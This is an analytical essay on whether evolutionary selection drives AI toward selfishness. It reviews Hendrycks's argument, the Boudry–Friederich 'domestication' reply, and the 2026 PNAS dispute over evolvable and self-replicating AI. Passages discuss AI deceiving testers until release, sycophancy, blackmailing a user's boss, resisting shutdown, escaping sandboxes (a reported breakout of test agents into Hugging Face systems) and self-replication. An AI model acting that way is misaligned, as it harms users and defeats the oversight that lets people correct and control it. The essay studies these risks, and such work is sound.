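One cause is kinship. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out, a gene for helping relatives spreads when

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of one half. A bird that gives up one chick so that her sister can raise three more therefore spreads her genes, since half of three is more than one. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) People are much more closely related to cows than to any AI, so r is practically zero and no benefit to us would be large enough.

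Another cause is reciprocity, in which animals help those that may help them later. Hendrycks thinks this would protect people only while they had something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, for example, because ravens have little to offer them. Selection among groups wouldn't protect people either, because a team of AIs would do better without human members who slowed it down.

Hendrycks also considers whether very intelligent AIs would work out for themselves that harming people is wrong. For this to protect people, there must be moral truths that reason can discover, those truths must favor humans, and AIs must choose to act on them. He thinks it would be foolish to rely on all three.

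These are good reasons not to expect kindness from AIs that have no obligation to us. But they don't explain why dogs are friendly to people, who are not their kin. Friendly dogs spread because people breed them, whether or not the dogs do anything for people in return.

Hendrycks's remedies would give people more of this influence. Developers could train AIs to weigh several moral theories against one another. They could add a separate module, called an artificial conscience, to block harmful actions, and they could inspect the AI's internal workings for signs of deception. Cooperating AIs could restrain any one of them that sought too much power, though they might also collude against people. Hendrycks also wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, and to withhold legal rights from AIs for several decades.

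Hendrycks also suggests designing AIs so that they can't spread without us, which would preserve the dependence that Butler counted on. He expects selection to undo this design eventually, so he relies mostly on firms and countries cooperating to remove the competitive pressure.

### Cowen asks for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen was unpersuaded. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he complained that Hendrycks offered verbal arguments in a field that has many mathematical models. He reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent, and asked how anyone could justify giving that figure without a model.

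Cowen wanted a model to include two things. The first is that people will use and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, and few people want a ruthless assistant. The second is that people can reward AIs by results. An owner who cannot watch a manager closely, for example, can let the manager keep all profit above a fixed sum, and a manager who doesn't mind risk will then work as hard as the owner wants. If AIs did no useful work, people would stop investing in them.

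The request for a model is fair, since changing one number in the fraud example reverses the result. The contract is less convincing because it works only on an agent that wants the payment and can't just take it. As for pleasing people, Hendrycks expects both usefulness and the mere appearance of usefulness to spread, so much depends on how well customers can tell the two apart.

### Breeding and blind selection

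The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich wrote the most detailed reply. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think Hendrycks's conclusion depends on a narrower kind of selection, in which no one does the choosing.

To explain the difference, they use an idea from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. He places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", in which each direction measures one feature:

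- How accurately parents pass on their characteristics.
- Whether success depends on an individual's own characteristics or on luck. Lightning that kills one of two identical sheep tells us nothing about either sheep.
- Whether small changes in design usually make small differences to success, so that improvements can build up gradually.
- Whether only some parts of the individual reproduce, as with egg and sperm cells.

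Typical animal populations score high on all of these, which makes them paradigm cases of natural selection. Empires are a marginal case because they grow and shrink but have no clear offspring.

Boudry and Friederich consider AI development a marginal case of evolution in several ways. Developers make large changes deliberately, and they borrow ideas from rivals, though cornet designs evolved even though their makers also borrowed. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to whether an intelligent agent guides the process, a question Daniel Dennett had earlier asked about human culture.

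In the domestication reply, something is domesticated to the extent that humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems are still fully domesticated by this test. GPT-5 exists because a company decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed and reproduced in the wild, and programmers, customers and regulators all influence which systems succeed.

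Boudry and Friederich's main example is the breeding of gentle dogs. People have also bred fighting dogs, so the result depends on what the breeders want. Boudry and Friederich accept that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", because an army could breed AIs to kill.

In a plain-language summary of Boudry and Friederich's argument, Boudry adds that domestication has never fully removed an animal's wild inheritance. Dogs still bite and sheep still struggle at slaughter, because breeders started with animals that had evolved to survive. AI has no wild ancestors, so its developers may have an easier job than dog breeders. He thinks AIs shouldn't have any instinct for self-preservation.

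The reassurance would not apply to feral AIs, meaning AIs that copy themselves without supervision and whose copies vary and compete for money and computing time. Boudry and Friederich would expect such AIs to develop the same dangerous traits that Hendrycks expects.

### Whether competition leaves the breeder in charge

Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply. In an appendix, he argues that people who select AIs under competitive pressure choose what keeps them in business, which may not be what they want. He therefore regards nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection.

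Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power both became much safer in competitive industries. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.

These examples show that competition does not always make products dangerous. But airline passengers have an unusually strong interest in safety because a crash could kill them, and crashes are widely reported. Cigarettes sold well for decades in a competitive market while their harm built up slowly. AI could resemble either industry, depending on who is harmed and how soon anyone notices.

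Companion chatbots are a hard case for the domestication reply. Hendrycks discusses Xiaoice, a Chinese service that offers users a digital girlfriend, and points out that people who rely on an AI for affection will resist switching it off. If customers pay for chatbots they feel attached to, firms will select for that quality, and the systems will become harder to remove even though nobody planned it.

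OpenAI's GPT-4o offers some evidence for each side. In April 2025 the company acted as a competent breeder would, withdrawing an update within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. But when OpenAI replaced the model that August, users who were attached to it protested, and their protests led the company to restore a model it had wanted to retire, though only for paying customers.

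War is another hard case because a government may accept some risk that its weapons will turn on it, even though, as Boudry points out, no government wants such weapons. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons but are certain to lose the war without them. They might well take the risk.

### What the breeder cannot see

Breeders also see how an animal behaves without knowing why. Boudry and Friederich note that this was normal before modern genetics, and that crops such as potatoes sometimes turned poisonous as a result. They conclude that even when people don't understand what causes the traits they select for, their selection isn't blind in the way that favors selfishness.

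Hen breeding suggests that even when people completely control animals' reproduction, what they measure can affect how aggressive the animals become. If a farmer breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs in crowded cages, some of those hens may be bullies that lay more because they keep the others from the food. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir instead bred from whole cages that did well, and deaths among the birds fell steeply within a few generations.

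AI adds the possibility of deception, because a selfish system that understood how people were selecting it could behave well until its release. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They also see no reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

The circularity objection applies to a system that plans its deception, but selection can produce the same pattern without a plan, as when Ofria's programs in Avida evolved to pass his speed test.

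Whether a hidden fault spreads among AI systems depends on how much more popular it makes them and how many of the faulty ones testers remove. Suppose the fault makes a system 5 percent more popular in each generation, and testers remove 10 percent of the faulty systems each time. The ratio of faulty to sound systems is then multiplied by 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945 per generation, so the faulty ones gradually disappear. If testers catch only 4 percent, the factor is 1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008, and the fault slowly spreads. Nobody has measured either number for AI. A fault can spread this way only if it makes the system more popular, which is easier to imagine for flattery than for a desire to rule.

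The reply also doesn't show that AIs able to redesign themselves would be safe. Boudry and Friederich argue that such AIs would plan their own evolution, so selection would still not be blind. But dogs are gentle because people chose to breed gentle dogs, whereas these AIs would choose their own traits, and their foresight would protect us only if their goals matched ours. Boudry and Friederich grant that such a future could be catastrophic and deny only that natural selection would be the cause.

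### Systems that never had to survive

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen goes further than Boudry and Friederich. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that AI has no motive to dominate anyone because it has never had to keep itself alive.

An organism must constantly take in food and repair itself or die. Selection removed the organisms that did this badly, and the survivors have internal mechanisms that correct harmful behavior before selection removes them too. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Competition for resources also gave animals a drive to acquire them and to dominate rivals. A language model does nothing to maintain itself and stops running if the power fails.

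According to Heylighen, selection has shaped AI, but it has favoured usefulness. Training reinforces answers that people approve of, which tends to make a model submissive. He thinks the danger is that models agree too readily, and cites cases in which chatbots encouraged vulnerable users in their delusions or towards suicide.

This is a good argument against assuming that every intelligent system shares our ambitions, but a weaker reason to dismiss the risk altogether, because a system can do harm while pursuing someone else's goal. Heylighen himself imagines an AI that tries to save its user's job by finding material to blackmail the boss. He trusts developers to train such behavior away, but that depends on how much of it they can detect.

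He also argues that no machine could seize power by removing every obstacle to its goal, because the possible obstacles are endless. But a system doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to predict that being switched off would stop it from finishing a task.

K. Eric Drexler, who warned in 1986 about replicators that could destroy the biosphere, is much less worried about what AI wants. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) cautions that every intelligence we knew before AI came from biological evolution, and that this has shaped our intuitions. His objection depends on what selection acts on in machine learning.

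During ordinary training, a program measures the error in a model's answers and slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce it. The adjusted model replaces the old one, so there is no population of models competing to survive. This process favors a tendency towards self-preservation only if it also reduces the error. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, similarly contrasts the permanent drives of evolved creatures with the narrow, temporary goals people give software.

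The point is a strong argument against the idea that training automatically produces a survival instinct. But it doesn't fully answer Hendrycks, because selection also happens outside training, when developers choose which designs to continue and customers choose which products to use. A trait that training produced by accident could still spread this way if it helped the product sell.

### What would count as evidence

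Much of the evidence people cite fits both views. Software that replaces clerks, for example, is selfish by Hendrycks's definition and domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's. A single deceptive model doesn't settle the matter either, because Boudry and Friederich doubt only that selection will build up such behavior over generations.

A trend across several generations of models would be more informative, as long as researchers measured it with tests that developers had not used to choose among the models. Otherwise the models might only have become better at passing the tests.

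Hendrycks's case would be stronger if manipulation or resistance to shutdown became more common on such tests while developers were trying to reduce it. It would be stronger still if the most careful firms lost customers to less careful ones. Boudry and Friederich's case would be stronger if these traits became rarer and stayed rare after release, and if customers left firms whose systems caused harm. Neither result would be much evidence about AIs that copied themselves without supervision, because both sides already expect those to be dangerous.

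## The 2026 dispute over AI that could evolve by itself

In April 2026 three European scientists warned in *PNAS*, the journal of the American National Academy of Sciences, that AI may soon evolve without human control. They were Viktor Müller, who studies how viruses evolve; Luc Steels, who founded the AI laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel; and Eörs Szathmáry, a theoretical biologist known for his work on major transitions in evolution, in which a new kind of unit begins to reproduce and undergo selection.

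The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reproduces the paper's abstract, which defines "evolvable AI" as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. This covers more than whole models. Developers also copy and alter prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), adapters (small files that adjust a large model for a particular job) and the code that lets a model use tools. An agent may combine an adapter from one source with tools from another, just as a cornet's valves and bell may have different ancestors.

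### Breeders and ecosystems

In what the three scientists call the breeder scenario, people control reproduction and decide what counts as success. In the ecosystem scenario, variants spread by their own success in an open environment. Boudry and Friederich had made nearly the same distinction, between domesticated and feral AI.

Breeding is already common in AI. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several of the paper's examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve prompts by varying them and keeping those that work best. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning.

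The evidence about ecosystems comes from simulated worlds such as Tierra. According to the abstract, selfish replication there "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation". "Reliably" is a little strong, because programs in standard Avida, another simulated world, have separate memories, which rules out Tierra's kind of parasite. The internet is more like Tierra, though, because computers routinely run strangers' code.

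### Learning that children inherit

An AI agent that works out how to fix a certain kind of error can write the method down, and every later copy can start with it, whereas a blacksmith's children are not born with his strong arms. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck.

AI can also borrow ready-made parts. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the biologist Rob Brooks compares this with bacteria that pick up resistance genes from quite different bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutation. A language model could predict what it needs to survive and then look for code that provides it.

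Planning changes and borrowing ready-made code could both make useful variants far more common. If one random change in 10,000 improves a program but one planned change in ten does, planning cuts the number of attempts needed per improvement to about a thousandth. But faster evolution doesn't determine who selects the variants. A company that breeds agents benefits just as much, and its security staff can borrow ready-made code too.

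### Danger before human-level intelligence

Much of the worry about AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every mental task. In a passage Boudry quotes, the three scientists call AGI an arbitrary threshold. They think the point at which AI becomes complex enough to evolve further complexity may matter more. This idea is close to von Neumann's minimum number of parts.

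*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the rabies virus as the main example. The virus has no brain, yet it manipulates mammals in ways that help it spread. It is a fair example of a simple replicator exploiting a much cleverer host. But rabies adapted to the mammalian nervous system over a very long period of selection, which a newly escaped program would not have had. A language model might not need that time, since it has learned how people persuade and flatter one another from an enormous amount of human writing.

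The press release also claims that people and AI share resources, so an efficient self-replicating system "will sooner or later divert resources that are vital to our survival". This conclusion is premature while AI still depends on people for maintenance. The three scientists acknowledge this dependence, according to The Brighter Side of News.

The three scientists base their warning about control on an analogy with antibiotic resistance. Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, a thousand of them resistant, and each dose kills 99.9 percent of the ordinary ones and none of the resistant ones. After one dose, about a million ordinary bacteria remain, and about one survivor in a thousand is resistant. After two doses, about half the survivors are resistant. The scientists expect any imperfect control on evolving AI to likewise favor variants that get around it.

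The neurologist Steven Novella makes the same comparison in *Evolving AI* (2026). He wonders whether even a sandbox, a test environment cut off from other computers, could contain a deceptive system, since it might trick its users into releasing it.

The comparison with antibiotic resistance holds only if some members of the population can resist the control and survive to reproduce. A single dose would probably kill all of a population of just 20 bacteria if none were resistant. The argument therefore supports acting while copies of the AI are few and alike. Controls that sometimes fail can still be worth keeping, as antibiotics have saved a great many lives despite resistance.

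### Can people go on breeding cleverer AI?

The three scientists doubt that the breeder scenario is stable. Farmers select cows for milk and maize for large ears, traits that don't help either species escape, but AI is selected for cognitive ability, which could eventually let it outwit its developers.

Boudry replies with the example of chess programs. Developers have selected them for strength for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that can run commands on a computer has many more ways to cause trouble as its ability grows, whether or not it has any desire to escape.

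The three scientists also draw too sharp a contrast with farm animals. Breeders have selected animals partly for tameness, which directly affects how easily people can control them, and developers select AI partly for obedience. Nobody knows whether selection for ability or selection for obedience will have more effect as AI improves.

The other disagreement is over how many breeders there are. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its internal numbers. The three scientists think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for whatever keeps users online, and criminals for whatever gets past a filter. Boudry answers that thousands of independent farmers bred the old crop varieties and dogs. He argues that people with different tastes select for different traits, which makes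 it less likely that one selfish type of AI will take over.

He is right that a scenario with many breeders is still a breeder scenario. But variety among breeders doesn't help much if a single release is enough to do the damage. If 1,000 groups each have a 0.1 percent chance per year of releasing a self-copying system, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 63 percent.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

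The two sides disagree most concretely about an experiment from 2025. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed the "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible to find, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and some code that lets it run commands and edit files. It then repeats a cycle:

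1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores raise an agent's chance of being the parent, and having many working children already lowers it, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system gives the child ten programming tasks to check that it can still edit code, and tests the more promising children on further tasks.
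5. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system discards the rest.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two sets of programming problems. On SWE-bench, which uses faults in real software, the agents' success rate rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Among other things, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and a way to review their own work.

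Keeping weak agents in the archive helped because some of them later had useful descendants. A version that always built on the newest agent did worse. A version in which the original agent made all the changes also did worse, which suggests that the agents had become better at improving agents.

The agents meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection because they differ, children inherit their parents' code, and some agents have more children than others. The inheritance is partly Lamarckian, because a parent passes on what it learned from its failures. But only the code around the language model evolved, not the model itself.

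The three scientists present this system as a step toward the ecosystem scenario. Boudry objects that people wrote the tests that largely decide which agents reproduce. He illustrates the point with a line from the AI model Claude that compares the system to a corn breeder and Tierra to bacteria exposed to antibiotics.

Boudry is clearly right about selection. Unlike Tierra, this system picks parents largely by their scores, using a fixed procedure that the agents can't change. The three scientists have a point about variation, because nobody told the agents which features to add. If each agent had to earn the money for its next copy, a similar cycle could produce uncontrolled selection. The agents would then have to find customers and computers, which is much harder than passing a programming test.

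Later systems leave less of the procedure fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses agents by how promising their descendants are as a group. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Such agents could depart further from their designers' expectations, but editing that procedure doesn't enable them to keep running after people stop the experiment.

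### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry had first replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an article in the magazine Quillette. He then sent *PNAS* a short commentary, "Domesticated, not feral", in which he agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but calls the three scientists' view of how close it is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), and Boudry responded again on his blog.

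Müller and colleagues begin with the precautionary principle. As worded in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, it holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

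Boudry objects that people who apply the principle weigh the dangers of a new technology but not its benefits. His examples include the countries that suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. But he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may need a special rule.

The Rio wording is more moderate than the conclusion Müller and colleagues draw from it, because judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires weighing its costs. For self-copying AI, however, the two sides hardly differ in practice. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Such a ban would probably cost little, since few customers need software that copies itself without permission.

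Müller and colleagues next argue that testing will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that developers will judge a complex system by its behavior without understanding how it works inside. They may therefore miss rare failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. If customers then give the system ten million tasks a day, it will fail about a hundred times daily.

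Boudry accepts that this is probably true and "not without risk", but repeats that dog breeders long managed without genetics. That precedent understates the risk. Dogs differ from one another and a vicious one bites the people near it, whereas copies of one AI model share the same hidden fault, so the same unusual situation could trigger it everywhere on the same day. This is still a danger of bad breeding, though, and would exist even if no AI ever reproduced by itself.

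Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about deception. They fear that a deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including reproduction with variation. Boudry denies that today's models deceive in the biological sense, because deception in that sense must help the deceiver survive or reproduce. He says that a model in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write, just as it will declare its love in a romance. Laboratories also retrain models that behave this way, so he expects deception to reduce a model's success.

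That expectation is reasonable only for deception the laboratories detect, for the same reason that Ofria's speed test failed in Avida. Boudry's distinction is also little help to a user who loses money because a model gave false information, since the loss is the same whether or not the model gained anything.

The April paper also asks whether AI is approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID virus descended from viruses that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas people have always controlled the breeding of AI. Müller and colleagues reply that their point was that the ways a new animal disease could arise were known in advance, and that stricter regulation could have limited them. Boudry doubts that anybody knew all the ways, and notes that many epidemiologists had expected influenza.

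The April paper already contained a better answer to Boudry. AI can borrow parts, so an escaped system wouldn't have to evolve every dangerous ability from scratch. It might start with everything people have published about breaking into computers.

If AI did go feral, Boudry would expect a long arms race in which tame AIs hunt the wild ones and neither side wins for good. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. However, a fungus that people carried around the world has driven dozens of frog species to extinction, partly because it can live on other species when one of its hosts becomes rare.

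### When could a system become a lineage?

The April paper proposes controls meant to break the cycle of reproduction and selection. AI systems would need human approval before deploying or hosting themselves, and reviewers would check where adapters and merged models came from. The paper also proposes licenses, audits and regular tests for deception. In its press release, the institute says central human control over reproduction must be "absolute and complete".

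Control probably cannot be absolute, because people can already download capable models and modify them at home. By the paper's own argument, imperfect control will favor the variants that escape it. Removing heredity or variation would avoid part of this problem, since copies that never differ cannot evolve resistance. Freitas and Merkle's broadcast architecture, which keeps the instructions for copying outside the replicators, works on this principle.

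Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter in *PNAS* on 10 July, think regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They suggest asking of each system whether it can become a lineage, and they list five properties to check:

- The system can copy itself or start new instances of itself.
- Something persists from one version to the next, such as prompts, memories, adapters, tools or code.
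- Something produces variation, for example rewriting, further training or merging with other models.
- Rewards, benchmarks, popularity, sales, survival or success at evading controls favor some variants over others.
- The system can act on its surroundings, for example through a browser, rented computers or a robot.

The list corrects the common mistake of examining only the model. A model whose internal numbers never change can still be part of an evolving system if its notes and tools change and its copies inherit them.

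But the Darwin Gödel Machine arguably has all five properties, even though its makers ran it in a sandbox under supervision. The list puts benchmarks and evasion under the same heading, although people choose only the benchmarks. A regulator would also need to ask whether the variants could keep spreading after people stopped selecting them.

Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to record which versions each agent descends from, which would help investigators trace a fault through later versions. They would also forbid agents from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves unsupervised, and would require developers to be able to revoke each variant. These rules are clear for companies that obey them, but they set no numerical limit on evolvability. Developers also can't revoke a variant that thousands of people have already downloaded.

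### What AI can copy now

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on component skills of self-replication, such as acquiring computing resources. It found that success rates rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years, but cautioned that success in a simplified test does not mean a model could replicate itself in real conditions. For example, if copying required six steps and a model managed each one 60 percent of the time, it would complete all six in about 5 percent of attempts. Retries would raise that rate, and defenders trying to stop the model would lower it.

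Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or onto computers they had no permission to use. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment, or sandbox, and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in seems to support Novella's doubts about sandboxes, although breaking into a computer is not the same as reproducing.

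Copying alone would not make AI evolve. Hintze (2026) points out in the experimental paper *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that copies its own file makes a perfect copy, so selection has no new variants to act on. Perfect copies could still do harm just by multiplying, as Drexler's replicators could.

Hintze then built very small language models whose copies do vary. Each model writes a program of about 1,800 characters. Running the program trains a new model to write the same program, so the text serves as both instructions to follow and something to copy, like von Neumann's description. Everything ran in a sandbox. In three generations of 20 offspring each, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and all the others had fatal errors.

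Hintze next added about 1,000 characters of comments, which the computer ignores. One model made a harmless error in a comment. All 20 of its offspring inherited the error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them. The models therefore had heritable variation, and in further experiments selection improved them. Selection also favors more accurate copying. A language model, unlike any organism, could reduce its copying errors to zero, and its line would then stop evolving.

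These models had at most 1.2 million adjustable numbers. Hintze also tried a real language model that was about 500 times larger but still small by current standards. Training its offspring took billions of words or word fragments and days of computing, and passed on only part of the parent's knowledge. Hintze concludes that large models can't feasibly reproduce this way for now, and that a current model spreading secretly would be easy to detect because of the computing it would need.

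Cost is a weaker safeguard against other kinds of inheritance. Hintze discusses, but did not test, a cheaper method in which a model copies its file exactly and then trains the copy a little on inherited texts that vary. The Darwin Gödel Machine didn't need even that training, since its agents passed on changes in code while the model stayed the same. An agent that copied itself together with its revised notes and tools could, in principle, have heritable variation for little more than the cost of copying a file. There is no public evidence that any AI system has sustained this in the open over generations without people supplying the computers and paying for the electricity.

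## Humans and machines as one evolving unit

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear a major transition that leaves people behind. The main alternative is a transition in which people and machines become parts of one unit that reproduces and evolves as a whole.

### Bernal's mechanical man

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the British physicist J. D. Bernal extended Samuel Butler's view of machines as limbs. He imagined people giving up most of the body and connecting the brain to mechanical senses and limbs. He considered ordinary man an evolutionary dead end and argued that mechanical man, who seemed to break with organic evolution, continued it.

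It isn't obvious what mechanical man would gain on Earth, since someone with an ordinary body can operate the same machines from a desk. The advantage is clearer in space, where a person without lungs or a stomach would need far less oxygen and food. But the brain needs oxygen and food too, so the same reasoning counts against keeping it. Bernal expected his space dwellers to feel more and more "the advantage of containing no organic material at all", and the probes that have since visited the planets were uncrewed.

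Bernal expected that, at an earlier stage, people would live in hollow globes about ten miles across, with perhaps twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants each. The globes would be built mostly from asteroids and powered by sunlight. A globe would probably reproduce much as a single-celled animal does, by building a second globe against its outer shell and releasing the new one once it could support itself. As the globes multiplied, they would compete for sunlight and for the matter they needed to grow.

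Bernal also imagined people moving constantly between the globes and the Earth. A new globe could therefore take its design from its parent while its people came from anywhere, so the combination of people and machinery would not have a lineage, even though the design would.

Bernal gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of coming true, and he doubted that everyone would take part. Scientists, technicians and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, might alter themselves and leave the rest behind. Bernal thought this split would be difficult while science had to recruit talented people from the whole population and scientists felt that they belonged to humanity, but he expected both obstacles to weaken. If the groups did split, merging with machines would end the competition only for those who had merged. The altered group might reduce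 the numbers of the others "in self-defense", or move into space and leave the Earth as a "human zoo".

### What makes two organisms one

In a major transition in individuality, units that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole. Multicellular bodies arose this way from closely related single cells. Unrelated organisms can also make this transition, as when an archaeon and a bacterium, two very different microbes, merged to form the ancestor of the complex cells of animals, plants and fungi. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds nearly all the cell's genes, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy.

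Unrelated partners face a special difficulty in forming one evolving unit, because their offspring must inherit both partners together. If a host does unusually well with one kind of bacterium but its offspring pick up their bacteria at random from their surroundings, the good combination disappears with the parent, however many offspring it leaves. Mitochondria avoid this problem because both halves of a dividing cell get some. Aphids likewise pass the bacteria they need on to their young. People pick up many of their gut microbes from other people, so a person and those microbes don't form a unit in this sense.

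This meaning is much narrower than the everyday sense of merging. *Instrumental succession*, which argues for pursuing a merger, claims that one is already under way because language models are built from human thought. A library is also built from human thought, but it and its readers don't reproduce as a unit.

A unit of selection does not have to be a single mind. A beehive reproduces as a whole, although no bee shares another's memories. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) therefore asks what further organization would make a human–AI pair a cognitive individual as well as an evolutionary one. Bernal had imagined the reverse, with brains communicating so closely that the separate self weakens, whether or not they share descendants.

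The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks that an outsider can impose joint inheritance on partners that have no bond of their own. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he illustrates this with an experiment on two kinds of bacteria that differed only in color, red or green. His colleagues put equal numbers of both into each of 60 wells. Every two days they discarded the 30 mixtures furthest from an even balance and started two new wells from each of the others, using about 100 cells per well.

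Green cells grew slightly faster, and when the researchers chose wells at random, green had taken over every well after 35 rounds. The mixtures survived when the researchers instead chose wells for their balance of colors. The bacteria didn't have to cooperate, because the researchers kept them together. Rainey expects that with more rounds the bacteria would evolve ways to maintain the balance themselves, but the support for this comes from mathematical models, not this experiment.

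### An assistant passed from mother to child

In Rainey's argument about people and AI, a law takes the place of the researchers. Phones already affect their owners' health, travel and choice of partner. AI on a personal device also learns from its owner, so people's devices come to differ. The devices can't reproduce, but people can copy what one has learned onto another. If a law required everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy its contents onto a device for each child, children would inherit genes and AI together, and nobody would have to alter the human genome. Something similar already happens when a child gets a parent's old phone with the apps still on it.

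Rainey considers the objection that hammers would qualify too, since they also affect how their owners fare and people also hand down their designs. He replies that a hammer can hardly learn from or respond to its owner. This is a reasonable answer, because learning would make AI vary much more between families than hammers do, which would give selection more to act on.

He thinks the AI should probably come from only one parent, as mitochondria do, because two inherited sets could conflict. Suppose 100 women have assistants that encourage them to see friends and go on dates, while another 100 have assistants that are such good company that the women stay at home. The first group has an average of 2.2 children each and the second 1.8. Every child gets a copy of the mother's assistant.

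- What varies is the assistants' habits, and with them how their owners live.
- A child inherits genes from both parents and the habits of the mother's assistant.
- Selection favors the pairings of person and assistant that leave more children.

The first group has 220 children and the second 180, so the sociable assistant's share rises from 50 to 55 percent. If half the children are daughters who live as their mothers did, the 110 daughters in the first group have 242 children and the 90 in the second have 162, which raises the share to 60 percent. Nobody has chosen sociable assistants, so the selection is uncontrolled, although people wrote the law that makes it possible.

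So far, however, selection has only changed which assistant is common. For person and assistant to evolve as a pair, genes that do well with a particular assistant must also stay with it. A woman's assistant is copied in full to her daughter's child, but only about a quarter of her genes are, so well-matched genes and assistants are soon separated. Matches held together much better in the microbes that gave rise to the first complex cells, because a microbe passes on all its genes when it divides.

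### Three routes

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, consider a different arrangement, in which an AI embedded in institutions worldwide does not reproduce but probably modifies its own code. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, summarizes a possible division of labor in which people supply reproduction and energy and AI is the hub for information.

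If there is only one such AI, selection can act only among people. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Bownds (2025) interprets the suggestion to mean that competition between cultures could become competition between hybrids of culture and AI. Rainey (2023) gives a reason for doubt. One society may replace another, as gray squirrels have replaced red ones in parts of Britain, but societies don't leave offspring the way beehives do.

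In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey addresses this difficulty by distinguishing three routes. "Autogenic" means that the new partner comes from within the lineage. AI fits this description because people made it, whereas the archaeon and the bacterium had separate ancestors. His best biological precedent is a contagious cancer of dogs, which began as the cells of one animal and now spreads from dog to dog. The cancer shows that something a lineage produces can become a separate evolving population, but it is still a parasite of dogs.

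In the first route, a central AI that does not reproduce would change which people leave the most children, much as dairy farming favored people who could digest milk as adults. Farming altered human genes without combining people and cows into a new individual, and Rainey agrees that central AI alone wouldn't combine people and AI into one either. It would come closer to doing so if institutions allowed people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system.

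In the second route, AI systems reproduce and evolve as their own lineages and then join with people, as the two microbes did. The AI systems' interests might diverge from ours, so people would need ways to punish bad partners or leave them. Schönfeldt thinks it remains unclear how people and replicating AI could come under selection together (*A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*).

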